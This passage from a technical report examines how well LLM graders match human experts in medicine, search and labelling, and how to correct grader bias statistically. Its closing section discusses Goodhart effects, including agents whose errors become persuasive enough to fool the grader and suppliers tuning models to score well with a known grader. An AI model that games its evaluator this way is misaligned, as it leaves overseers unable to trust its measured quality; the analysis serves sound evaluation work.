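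The 10.2% miss rate was the best result for error detection, while the worst combination of model and prompt missed 87% of the serious errors. But the grader with the fewest misses also raised many false alarms and had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists.

### A narrower task at the Mayo Clinic

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, report the best result in medicine. They studied 1,285 real exchanges between 112 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an AI assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from a procedure. Two physicians classified each exchange independently, then resolved their disagreements. The grader matched their final classification in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852.

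The grader had a much easier task than the ones in Rwanda and Germany. It first decided whether the patient's question fell within the assistant's remit. If so, it checked the answer against approved clinical guidance included in the prompt. If not, it checked whether the assistant had properly declined. The researchers had refined the prompt on 132 questions that physicians invented for the purpose, then froze it before the main test.

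| Physicians' verdict | Grader: correct | Grader: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (928) | 878 | 50 |
| Incorrect (357) | 35 | 322 |

The Mayo grader missed 35 of the 357 bad answers, or 9.8%, almost the same share as the best grader in the German letters. The match may be a coincidence, because the two tasks define an error differently, but a grader with 93% agreement can still miss one bad answer in ten. The Mayo grader did well at avoiding false alarms. Of the 372 answers it flagged, 322 were bad.

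Some of the 50 false alarms, where the grader flagged an answer that the physicians accepted, may have been fair criticism. Half of those answers gave relevant information without quite answering the patient's question, for instance about timing or technique.

Collaco and colleagues did not measure time or cost. They tested one assistant in one health system, and both the assistant and the grader run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another hospital would need to repeat the validation, paying two physicians to read a large sample, before the grader could reduce the amount physicians read.

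### Professional work and search

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) had experts in each occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took more than an hour. They planned nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. Testing a single model would therefore take 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

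The researchers therefore trained a grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Because experts disagree on nearly three comparisons in ten, a single verdict from either an expert or the grader is weak evidence about which piece of work is better. OpenAI describes the grader as faster and cheaper but doesn't say by how much. It does not offer automated results for every task or regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

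Search engines have needed human grading for much longer, because somebody has to decide whether each document is relevant to a query. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) puts the human work for a typical track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, at six trained assessors working full-time for several weeks.

Developers of search systems mostly want to know which system is better, and errors on individual documents can partly cancel out in that comparison. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model graders were too generous about individual documents, but their labels still ranked systems reliably on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top. The labels were inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents in the first ten results. A grader validated for one metric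 can therefore produce misleading rankings on another.

A model can also reach a correct verdict based on the wrong passage. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) asked models to mark the useful parts of relevant documents, and the models often marked different parts from the ones people had marked. The study concluded that models can greatly reduce human assessors' work but cannot replace them.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes using fine-tuned graders to measure relevance in live experiments on the company's search results. The paper reports that the savings allowed the team to grade more queries and choose the sample better, so that an experiment could detect smaller differences between two versions. Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't reduce a grader's consistent leniency.

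### Labels for training a classifier

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models at labelling training data, a task related to grading. The researchers wanted a small, cheap classifier to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for $316, and GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for $4.10, 77 times less. The researchers then trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels.

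The researchers used macro-F1 to score the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses hostile comments or flags harmless ones. It gives the hostile and harmless classes equal weight.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | Macro-F1 across the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.724–0.760 |
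| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

With equal numbers of labels, the two sources were about level. With the larger set from GPT-5.2, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions, though the fourth did worse. (Selecting the comments for the larger set cost another $6.)

The 99% saving is on training labels, not on evaluation. Random mistakes in training labels partly average out over thousands of examples, whereas in an evaluation the label is the result. The researchers also kept human labels for the test itself, which account for roughly $100 of the study's $416 labelling bill, so using GPT-5.2 instead of people for the 3,800 training labels saves about 75% of the total.

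Consistent mistakes do not average out in training either. Every model the researchers tried labelled far more comments about border control as hostile than people did, and for GPT-5.2 the gap was 49 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set were also more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was above 90% in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderation teams often send only low-confidence cases to a person, so people would review fewer of these mistakes.

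### Why the results differ

The kind of criterion probably matters most. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that its developers checked. Each HealthBench criterion belongs to a particular conversation, and the grader marks it as met or not met instead of scoring accuracy out of five. A criterion might require the answer to name a certain drug and its dose. A grader can look for that in the text, but to score "alignment with medical consensus" from 1 to 5, it must know the consensus and decide how far short the answer falls.

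Other benchmarks with specific criteria also report that model graders are on a par with experts. *PRBench* (2025) uses yes/no criteria for legal and financial tasks, and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) uses detailed criteria for financial research reports. Each figure in the table compares two individual raters.

| Study | What the rater decides | Grader and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven general scores from 1 to 5 | κ = 0.22 | κ = 0.32 |
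| *PRBench* | Whether the answer meets a specific criterion | κ = 0.60 | κ = 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Verdict on a report-specific criterion | κ = 0.69 | κ = 0.62 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% agreement | 71% agreement |

The kappas come from different tasks, and the first is weighted, so they can be safely compared only within each row. The specific criteria seem to have helped people as well as models.

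MedHELM, another medical benchmark, used five-point scales for accuracy, completeness and clarity instead of more specific criteria, and its developers still reported that model graders were on a par with clinicians. Williams and colleagues suspect that three broad criteria are too few to expose particular weaknesses. A single "completeness" score, for instance, would have hidden their finding that graders noticed missing information better than irrelevant information.

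The saving also shrinks because somebody has to write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. Grading costs little once the criteria exist. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark that checks research reports for specific required knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629, or about $0.27 each. But nobody can write such specific criteria in advance for questions customers haven't asked yet, so live monitoring has to rely mostly on general criteria, where graders do worse.

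Benchmark developers may also be tempted to keep only the criteria that models handle well. *FinResearchBench II* had three models apply 4,052 criteria and kept those on which all three agreed. Unanimity among the models was a good sign that they agreed with experts. When the models split, the experts also split in 60% of cases, but they were unanimous in the other 40%, or 245 criteria. A benchmark built this way will show high agreement between models and experts partly because it has dropped criteria that experts found clear and models found hard.

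Breaking a general question into parts is a cheaper remedy. Hakimi and colleagues replaced one question about hostility with two, first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrays these groups negatively. GPT-5.2 flagged 29 percentage points more comments about welfare and economic competition than people did when given the single question, but the gap fell to under one point with two questions. The researchers had originally split the question for the crowdworkers because they could barely agree on how to answer the single version.

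Pakull and colleagues lengthened their model graders' instructions with definitions from the manual used to train the human raters, and this increased every model's errors on the five-point scores. Showing example judgments reduced the errors of most models. No style of prompt improved grading in all three formats for any model, so a team that changes the format has to validate the grader again.

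### Language and local knowledge

In the Rwandan study, four of the five graders were further from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the result for Gemini was uncertain. The gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, while it shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. These changes are modest and were measured on only 108 questions. For Claude, the criterion mattered far more than the language. The German study had no English version of its documents, so it cannot show how much of the graders' trouble came from the language.

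Local knowledge may be the bigger problem. The Mayo grader was given the hospital's approved guidance. The model graders in the Rwandan study were given a rubric and a few examples, while the clinicians had spent years treating patients there. Williams and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt simple and think that adding Rwandan guidelines and local disease patterns might narrow the gap. That would also add to the set-up cost, and many poorer countries have no comprehensive guidelines.

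The result also depends on which humans the model is compared with. Hakimi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with crowdworkers, who had no special training in the subject, so matching them shows less than matching oncologists would.

### Errors on the human side

The clinicians in Rwanda were also biased. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for an answer by a fellow clinician as for one by an AI model. No model grader favoured its own family of models that strongly, though Gemini came closest, at 1.66 times. Some of the clinicians' preference could be sound judgment, since local colleagues may have given advice better suited to local clinics, but the study has no independent measure of quality to test this.

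Claude and Gemini had a much stronger tendency than the clinicians to give higher scores to longer answers, despite the instruction to ignore length. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude, and 3.38 for Gemini. Claude was still the closest to the clinicians overall.

The model graders were more consistent than people. When Williams and colleagues ran the same grader again on the same answers, kappa between the runs averaged 0.90. No two clinicians agreed nearly as closely, though the comparison is a little unfair because it measures the model's agreement with itself and the clinicians' agreement with each other. A consistent grader also repeats its errors, such as demographic bias.

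Blind comparison is also hard to arrange. The GDPval researchers removed model names from the files, but Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who recognized a model from these clues could have let an opinion of the company affect their judgment.

All of these studies treat human verdicts as the standard, so a model grader that disagrees with people counts as wrong even when it is right. This matters most on items where people disagree with each other. Pakull and colleagues therefore sorted items by how far the experts agreed. On the five-point scores, the graders diverged most from the experts on items where the experts were unanimous, which is where it is hardest to argue that the grader was right. Some of this comes from the divergence measure, which penalizes any deviation heavily when all the experts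 chose the same score. The average error in points was slightly smaller on those items than on the rest.

Several raters together make a better standard than one. The TikTok crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other, with an average kappa of 0.47 between pairs. An outside expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert's kappa averaged 0.65 with individual workers and was 0.73 with the majority verdict. On comments where the workers had been unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96% of the time.

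## Statistical theory: how many human ratings a model grader can replace

Many of the graders in those studies erred more in one direction than the other. Researchers can correct this bias statistically if people label a sample of the same outputs to measure it. The cost of model grading then depends heavily on the size of that sample. By the formulas in this section, the better graders described so far could replace between a third and 70% of the human labels a study would otherwise need.

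### Random error and bias

Suppose careful human raters would pass 76.9% of the replies from the shop's agent. The shop's model grader passes 95% of those replies and 30% of the rest, so it passes 80% overall. Grading more replies makes that 80% estimate more precise.

| Replies graded | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72.2–87.8% |
| 10,000 | 79.2–80.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 79.9–80.1% |

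The first interval is wide but contains the true rate, while the other two exclude it. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but the remaining 3.1 points are bias, which a larger sample does not reduce.

Grading the same reply several times has the same limitation. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) treats each grading as a true score plus noise that averages zero, and works out how to divide a fixed number of gradings among many replies. Its method grades replies more often when their scores vary more, and it matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many gradings. But assuming that the noise averages zero rules out bias. If a grader wrongly passes a stock apology on nine runs out of ten, averaging the ten runs doesn't correct the mistake and makes it look more certain.

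### Correcting the pass rate

The correction needs two numbers from the calibration set. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 0.70. If θ is the true pass rate, the grader's passes come partly from good replies and partly from bad ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

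θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, that is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

The denominator is also the fraction of a real change that appears in the raw score. With this grader, a true improvement of ten points raises the raw score by 6.5 points. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the denominator is 0 and no correction is possible.

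The bias also changes sign at a true pass rate of 85.7%, where this grader's two kinds of error cancel out. The raw score overstates the pass rate below that point and understates it above. A team that tracks the raw score as its product improves from poor to excellent will therefore see less progress than there was.

The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected rate is uncertain even after a million model gradings. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and an observed rate of 30%, estimating the corrected rate to within five points takes about 200 calibration labels.

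### When the grader's errors change

Now suppose the shop releases a new version of its agent. It gives as many bad replies as before, but they are more persuasive, with confident explanations and invented policy details. The grader's model and prompt are the same, but it now catches only half of the bad replies, so its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50.

The observed pass rate rises from 80% to 84.6%, although the agent is no better. The old correction, which still uses 0.70, puts the true pass rate at 84.0%, so the shop would conclude that it had risen by 7.1 points. This false gain is larger than the 4.6 points in the raw score because dividing by 0.65 magnifies any change. Regrading old replies wouldn't reveal the problem, since the grader scores them the same way as before.

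Specificity can also fall without any new kind of error. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad replies about deliveries and 50% of bad replies about refunds. If the bad replies are split evenly between the two topics, overall specificity is 0.70. If the delivery problems are then fixed and all the remaining bad replies concern refunds, specificity drops to 0.50.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven grader performance across a test set can make the results biased or unstable. Its method includes the grader's error rates in the estimate, and a second version lets those rates differ between groups of outputs. The shop could do the same with separate calibration sets for refunds and deliveries, but it would need more labels.

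### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the average score directly and also works for ratings from 1 to 5. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements, with examples from astronomy, ecology and the study of proteins. In its simplest form, it adds the average human-minus-grader gap to the grader's average:

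estimate = grader's average over all N outputs + average of (human score − grader's score) over n calibration outputs

Suppose the shop's grader passes 80% of 50,000 replies. People label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic, and pass 154, while the grader passes 160 of those 200. The average gap between human and grader is −6/200, or −3 percentage points, so the estimated human pass rate is 77%.

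The variance of the estimate is the variance of the gaps divided by n, plus the variance of the grader's scores divided by N. With 50,000 gradings, the second term is almost zero. If the grader and the people disagree on 22 of the 200 replies, the estimate is accurate to within about 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 points using the 200 human labels alone.

A poor grader can make this simple version less precise than the human labels alone. A later refinement multiplies all the grader's scores by a weight that shrinks toward zero as the grader becomes less informative. With the best weight, about 0.7 here, the margin falls to 4.3 points.

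Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the grader is. The basic method assumes that the calibration outputs and the rest come from the same population, so the shop can't label only the conversations that led to complaints. The grader must also be independent of the calibration data. A team that has tuned its grading prompt on those 200 replies needs another 200, because the gap between the grader's and the humans' ratings on the first set will look too small.

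The two corrections fail in different ways. The table shows the results of calibrating each one on the old version of the shop's agent and applying it to a new version.

| New version | True rate | Raw score | Sensitivity–specificity correction | Average-gap correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 76.9% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Really better | 90.0% | 88.5% | 90.0% | 85.4% |
| More persuasive errors | 76.9% | 84.6% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

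When the agent improves, the first correction still works because the grader's error rates on good and bad replies stay the same. The average gap becomes inaccurate because it depends on the proportion of bad replies. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true rate of the test data at 50% and varied that of the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Neither correction works if the grader's ability to spot bad replies changes.

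### From correlation to labels saved

With unlimited free gradings and the best weight, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² times the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores on individual outputs.

| Correlation ρ | Human labels still needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 81% |
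| 0.99 | 2% | 98% |

Because the correlation is squared, a moderate correlation saves far fewer human ratings than one might expect. A 98% saving, the figure AWS claims for cost, would need a correlation of about 0.99.

This formula requires the correlation for individual outputs, so Arena's figure of 0.98, which compares rankings of whole models, can't be used. The shop's grader has an item-level correlation of 0.68, which saves 47% of the labels. The Mayo Clinic grader's published counts give a correlation of 0.84, which saves 70%.

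High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. The two graders in the earlier kappa example both agreed with people on 90 of 100 replies. The one that passed every reply would save no labels, and the other would save 34%.

Disagreement between people also limits the saving. A human score depends partly on the answer and partly on who happened to read it, and no grader can predict the second part. If raters' individual quirks are independent, the largest possible saving equals the correlation between two people's scores. In *PRBench*, the kappa between two experts was 0.59. When two raters pass a similar share of items, kappa is close to the correlation, so even a perfect grader would save about 59% of single-expert labels there. The real grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.60, which implies a saving of only about 36%.

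A team can raise this ceiling by using the consensus of several raters as its standard, but then each label costs several times as much.

### When people alone do better

The sensitivity–specificity correction can be less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. Suppose the shop has a budget for 200 human labels. If it uses them to calibrate the grader and then grades an unlimited number of replies, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 6.2 points either way. If it instead reports the share of the 200 replies that people passed, without using the grader, the margin is 5.8 points.

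The sensitivity–specificity correction does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the grader's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. Prediction-powered inference uses them for both, so with the best weight it should do no worse than human ratings alone. That advantage depends on having calibration labels from the version under test, whereas the correction can reuse old labels as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed.

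Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the correction never helps unless that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it helps when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. With such a grader, human labels alone would be more precise for a product that already satisfies customers 95% of the time.

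They then checked real graders against this condition. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena between Alpaca-13B and other models, none of seven graders met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat answers, so the result depends on the task as much as on the grader. The Mayo grader would easily meet the condition.

### The factor-of-two limit

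Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, as may happen when a developer tests a new model, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a grader that agrees with the true verdicts at most 90% of the time makes at least 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. Suppose it makes exactly 100 mistakes. In the most helpful case, it catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, so half of its failing marks are mistaken. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true ones is then 0.44, so the developer saves 44% of the labels. If some of the mistakes are instead wrong answers that the grader passes, the saving is smaller.

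In general, if agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's own score, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for pass/fail scores, optimally weighted prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance of any unbiased method, so another unbiased method using the same data won't get around this limit.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample, and that the method treats the grader as a black box, without modelling which questions it finds hard. The paper discusses several ways to escape the limit:

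- Grading may be much easier than the task. The Mayo grader had approved guidance in its prompt. It disagreed with the physicians on 85 exchanges, while the assistant it was grading gave 357 bad answers.
- A strong model may be grading a much weaker one, for instance when a company tests a cheap model before putting it into a product.
- A team may have enough data to train a specialized grader.
- Dividing the outputs into groups and correcting each one separately can help a little, although in the paper's tests on frontier models the gain over ordinary grouped sampling rarely exceeded a factor of two.

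Letting the grader give a probability instead of a verdict usually increases the saving. The factor of two still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition on accuracy.

The limit loosens as the grader improves. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system it grades, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A 98% saving requires a factor of 50, so the grader can make at most one mistake for every 25 the system makes. An error rate that low is necessary but does not guarantee the saving. The Mayo grader made about one mistake for every four bad answers, which allows a factor of up to 8.4, but its actual factor is 3.4.

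In the paper's experiments, the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, where one model's answers served as the answer key for grading another, the possible gain with pass/fail scores exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 as the grader came close to two for some models but never reached it. The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so it still applies now that those graders are obsolete. A better grader helps only if it is better relative to the system it grades, and developers usually want to test their newest system.

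An uncorrected grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose it marks yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every new model is right wherever the grader is right. The models then differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. The grader marks correct answers to those questions as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues created improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers on MMLU. When GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, graded these versions, it ranked them badly out of order.

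A grader that agrees with people 90% of the time can still be biased by up to ten points in either direction, and the bias can differ between the models it grades. Without further assumptions, a developer could trust the order of two models only if their true scores were more than 20 points apart. The developer therefore has to estimate the bias again for each model.

### Comparing two versions

The main use of continuous evaluation is to check whether this week's version is better than last week's. If the shop knows each version's pass rate to within 4.3 points, it knows the difference between the two rates only to within about 6 points, and few weekly changes to an agent move its pass rate that much.

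*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to comparing two AI systems. Both systems answer the same questions, and people and the grader score both answers. The share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their grader scores. If that share averages 0.4 across pairs of systems, a team can reach the same conclusions with about 40% fewer human-labelled questions.

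The correlation between grader and human scores can be much lower for the difference between two systems than for single answers. Some questions are hard for both systems, and a grader can correlate well with people on single answers just by giving low scores on those questions. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty and leaves the difference between two similar answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70% for such comparisons.

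Gao and colleagues tested their method on six datasets from WMT, a series of machine-translation competitions. Having both systems translate the same passages was generally more efficient than giving them different ones. Gao and colleagues also offer a test for small samples, where the usual formulas for intervals are unreliable. The test requires the score differences to be distributed symmetrically.

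The direction of the correlation doesn't matter in their method. A grader that reliably gives the better translation a lower score still reduces the number of human labels needed, because the calibration set shows that its scores are reversed. Without the human labels, the same grader would consistently pick the wrong system.

### Choosing what people label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the theory into a plan for a study with two stages. A model grades every output, then people rate a random subset whose selection probabilities the researcher has set in advance. The formula for the sample sizes simplifies to:

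1/n* = ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n

Here n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a grader, n is the number it needs with one, and N is the number of gradings. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a grader, and ρ² is 0.70, about the level of the Mayo grader. With 2,000 gradings, it needs 65 human ratings. With about 400 gradings, 100 human ratings are enough. Even unlimited gradings would not reduce the number below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70).

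A researcher has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study before using the formula. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the main study will have too few human ratings and a wider interval than planned.

The human ratings can be spread unevenly across groups of outputs. In one of Kim's examples, 1,000 outputs fall into two equal groups, with ρ² at 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. An even spread would need about 101. Across the designs that Kim compared, moving ratings to where the grader is weak saved up to 12.9%, but barely more than 2% when the groups were moderately different. Badly chosen proportions can waste far more. Another design for the same example needs 195 human ratings to reach the same target, because it takes 150 from the group that the grader predicts well.

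Lee and colleagues instead choose how many good and bad replies go into the calibration set. A random sample of 200 of the shop's replies would contain about 154 good ones and 46 bad ones. Under their rule, it would contain roughly 124 good and 76 bad, which would reduce the margin from 6.2 to 5.8 points, the same as using people alone. But the shop would have to find 30 extra bad replies before anyone has labelled them. It could take them from complaints, but those replies may be easier to spot than typical bad ones, in which case the measured specificity would be too high.

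A team deciding whether a grader is good enough to use may need fewer human ratings if it selects the sample carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and has several models score the full dataset. It sends human raters the subset on which the grader's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full dataset. On average, this reduced the error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%, compared with random selection. The paper estimates savings of up to $1,041.67 for one medical dataset.

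The method does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but its typical error is smaller. It also uses agreement among models to predict agreement with people, but in the Rwandan study the models agreed with each other much more than with the clinicians.

For a fixed number of human ratings, a team can usually estimate an average score more precisely by rating more outputs than by having more people rate each one. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, differences in true quality and differences between raters each contribute a variance of 0.5. With 600 ratings, one rater for each of 600 outputs gives a margin of error of 0.08 points. Three raters for each of 200 outputs give a margin of 0.11, because averaging out the differences between raters doesn't make up for covering fewer outputs. Several raters per output are worth paying for when the team needs a reliable verdict on each output or wants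 to know where people disagree.

### Panels of graders

Adding more model graders costs little, but they tend to make the same mistakes. If each grader's errors have variance v and the correlation between any two graders' errors is r, the average of k graders has an error variance of:

v × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging the scores of 32 graders with independent errors would reduce the variance to 3% of one grader's. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.4, averaging reduces it only to 42%, about the same as 2.4 independent graders would. Adding more graders can't reduce it below 40%.

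*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured this on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Many people had labelled each question, which showed how human opinion was divided. The study compared the split among 32 models with the human split, then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human split equally closely.

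Together, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three sets. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised the figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When the researchers counted only whether each model matched the single accepted answer, the 32 models amounted to about two independent votes.

These are puzzles with fixed answer options, and grading long replies might give different numbers. The puzzle results are consistent with the Rwandan result, where averaging five graders did worse than using Claude alone. A prediction-powered estimate can also use a panel's average as its grader score, but the extra models help only if they raise the score's correlation with human ratings.

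The most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. Li and colleagues found that the strongest models gave largely the same answers, and that replacing at most two of them with models ranked 15th or lower improved panels of five and seven. Across these puzzles and a set of online comments, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the variety in the panel's errors rose by 25–56%.

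### Calibrating every release

The earlier yearly bill was based on a team buying 800 calibration labels once and grading 52,000 answers. If the grader's errors might change with every release, the team can't safely rely on the same labels all year.

Suppose the shop releases a new version each week, has the model grader grade 1,000 of its replies and has people label 200 of them. The 10,400 human labels a year cost $95,368 at the clinicians' rate of $9.17 each. With the same $20,000 for set-up and $6,344 for the model's gradings, the total is $121,712.

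The shop's grader has a ρ² of 0.47, so by Kim's formula, 200 human labels plus the 1,000 gradings are as precise as 320 human labels alone. Buying 320 labels a week would cost $152,589 a year. Using the grader saves 20% of that in the first year and would save 33% in later years, which have no set-up cost. The saving in the earlier example was 93% because it compared one calibration a year with paying people to grade all 52,000 answers. At *AlpacaFarm*'s price of 30 cents a rating, the 120 labels avoided each week would be worth only $1,872 a year, less than the gradings cost.

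The shop can spend less on labels if sensitivity and specificity stay the same across releases, because it can then pool the labels from all of them. But checking that they have stayed the same also takes labels, and specificity can only be measured on bad replies. A spot check of 50 random replies would contain 11 or 12 bad ones, which gives specificity a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way. That is too wide to reveal a fall from 0.70 to 0.50. If the agent gave good replies 97% of the time, even 200 labeled replies would include only about six bad ones.

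## Experiments on systems optimised against an automated grader

The shop's new agent, whose errors were more persuasive, was an invented example, but a team can end up with one like it by accident if it tries many versions and keeps the one the grader scores highest. Model-based grading makes this affordable. Testing 100 variants of a prompt on 200 conversations each takes 20,000 gradings, which would cost $183,400 at the Rwandan clinicians' rate and $2,440 at the model's.

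### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization breaks the statistical link between a goal and the measure used in its place. The paper describes four variants, all of which can affect grading.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. With any inexact measure, a variant's score is its true quality plus some error, so the top scorer among many is usually lucky as well as good.

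In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the score was a good guide. Among the shop's ordinary replies, longer ones may be more helpful, and the grader may score them higher. A prompt that gets the top score by producing six paragraphs about a kettle is outside the range where that relationship held.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a sign of quality without changing the quality itself. For example, an agent's replies that quote the refund policy tend to be right, because the agent had to look the policy up. If a programmer tells the agent to quote the policy every time, the quotation is no longer evidence that the agent applied it.

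Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A supplier that knows which grader the shop uses could tune its model to score well with that grader and win the contract.

### The best of 100 variants

Suppose the shop tries 100 variants, and the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. If both are normally distributed, the winner scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average variant. Its expected true quality is the correlation times that score, or 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the score overstates the winner's lead by about one standard deviation.

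*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because a Bayesian adjustment corrects it. Here the adjustment multiplies the winner's score by the correlation of 0.6, which the shop needs human labels to know. The same variant still wins, since every score shrinks by the same proportion. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the loss from picking the wrong variant from the problem of an exaggerated score. The loss depends only on which variant the team picks. The exaggerated score does harm when someone relies on the number, for instance to decide whether a better prompt justifies a higher running cost.

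Normally distributed errors are a mild case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough compared with large differences in true quality, the correlation between score and true quality becomes negative among the top scorers. For example, a grader might have a rare fault that gives top marks to one variant in 100, though that variant's true quality is only average.

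| Variants tried | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality if 1 variant in 100 triggers the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.00 |

A batch of 100 variants has a 63% chance of including at least one that triggers the fault, and a batch of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. With this grader, the shop would do better to try 10 variants than 1,000.

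### Keeping whatever scores better

A team optimises against the grader only if it acts on the scores. Most teams do, by shipping changes that raise the score and dropping the others. That is selection among variants, so the best-of-100 example applies to them. In training, a program uses the score as a reward and adjusts the model thousands of times. Training experiments therefore show how bad the problem can get, and a team that only uses the scores to choose between changes should expect something milder.

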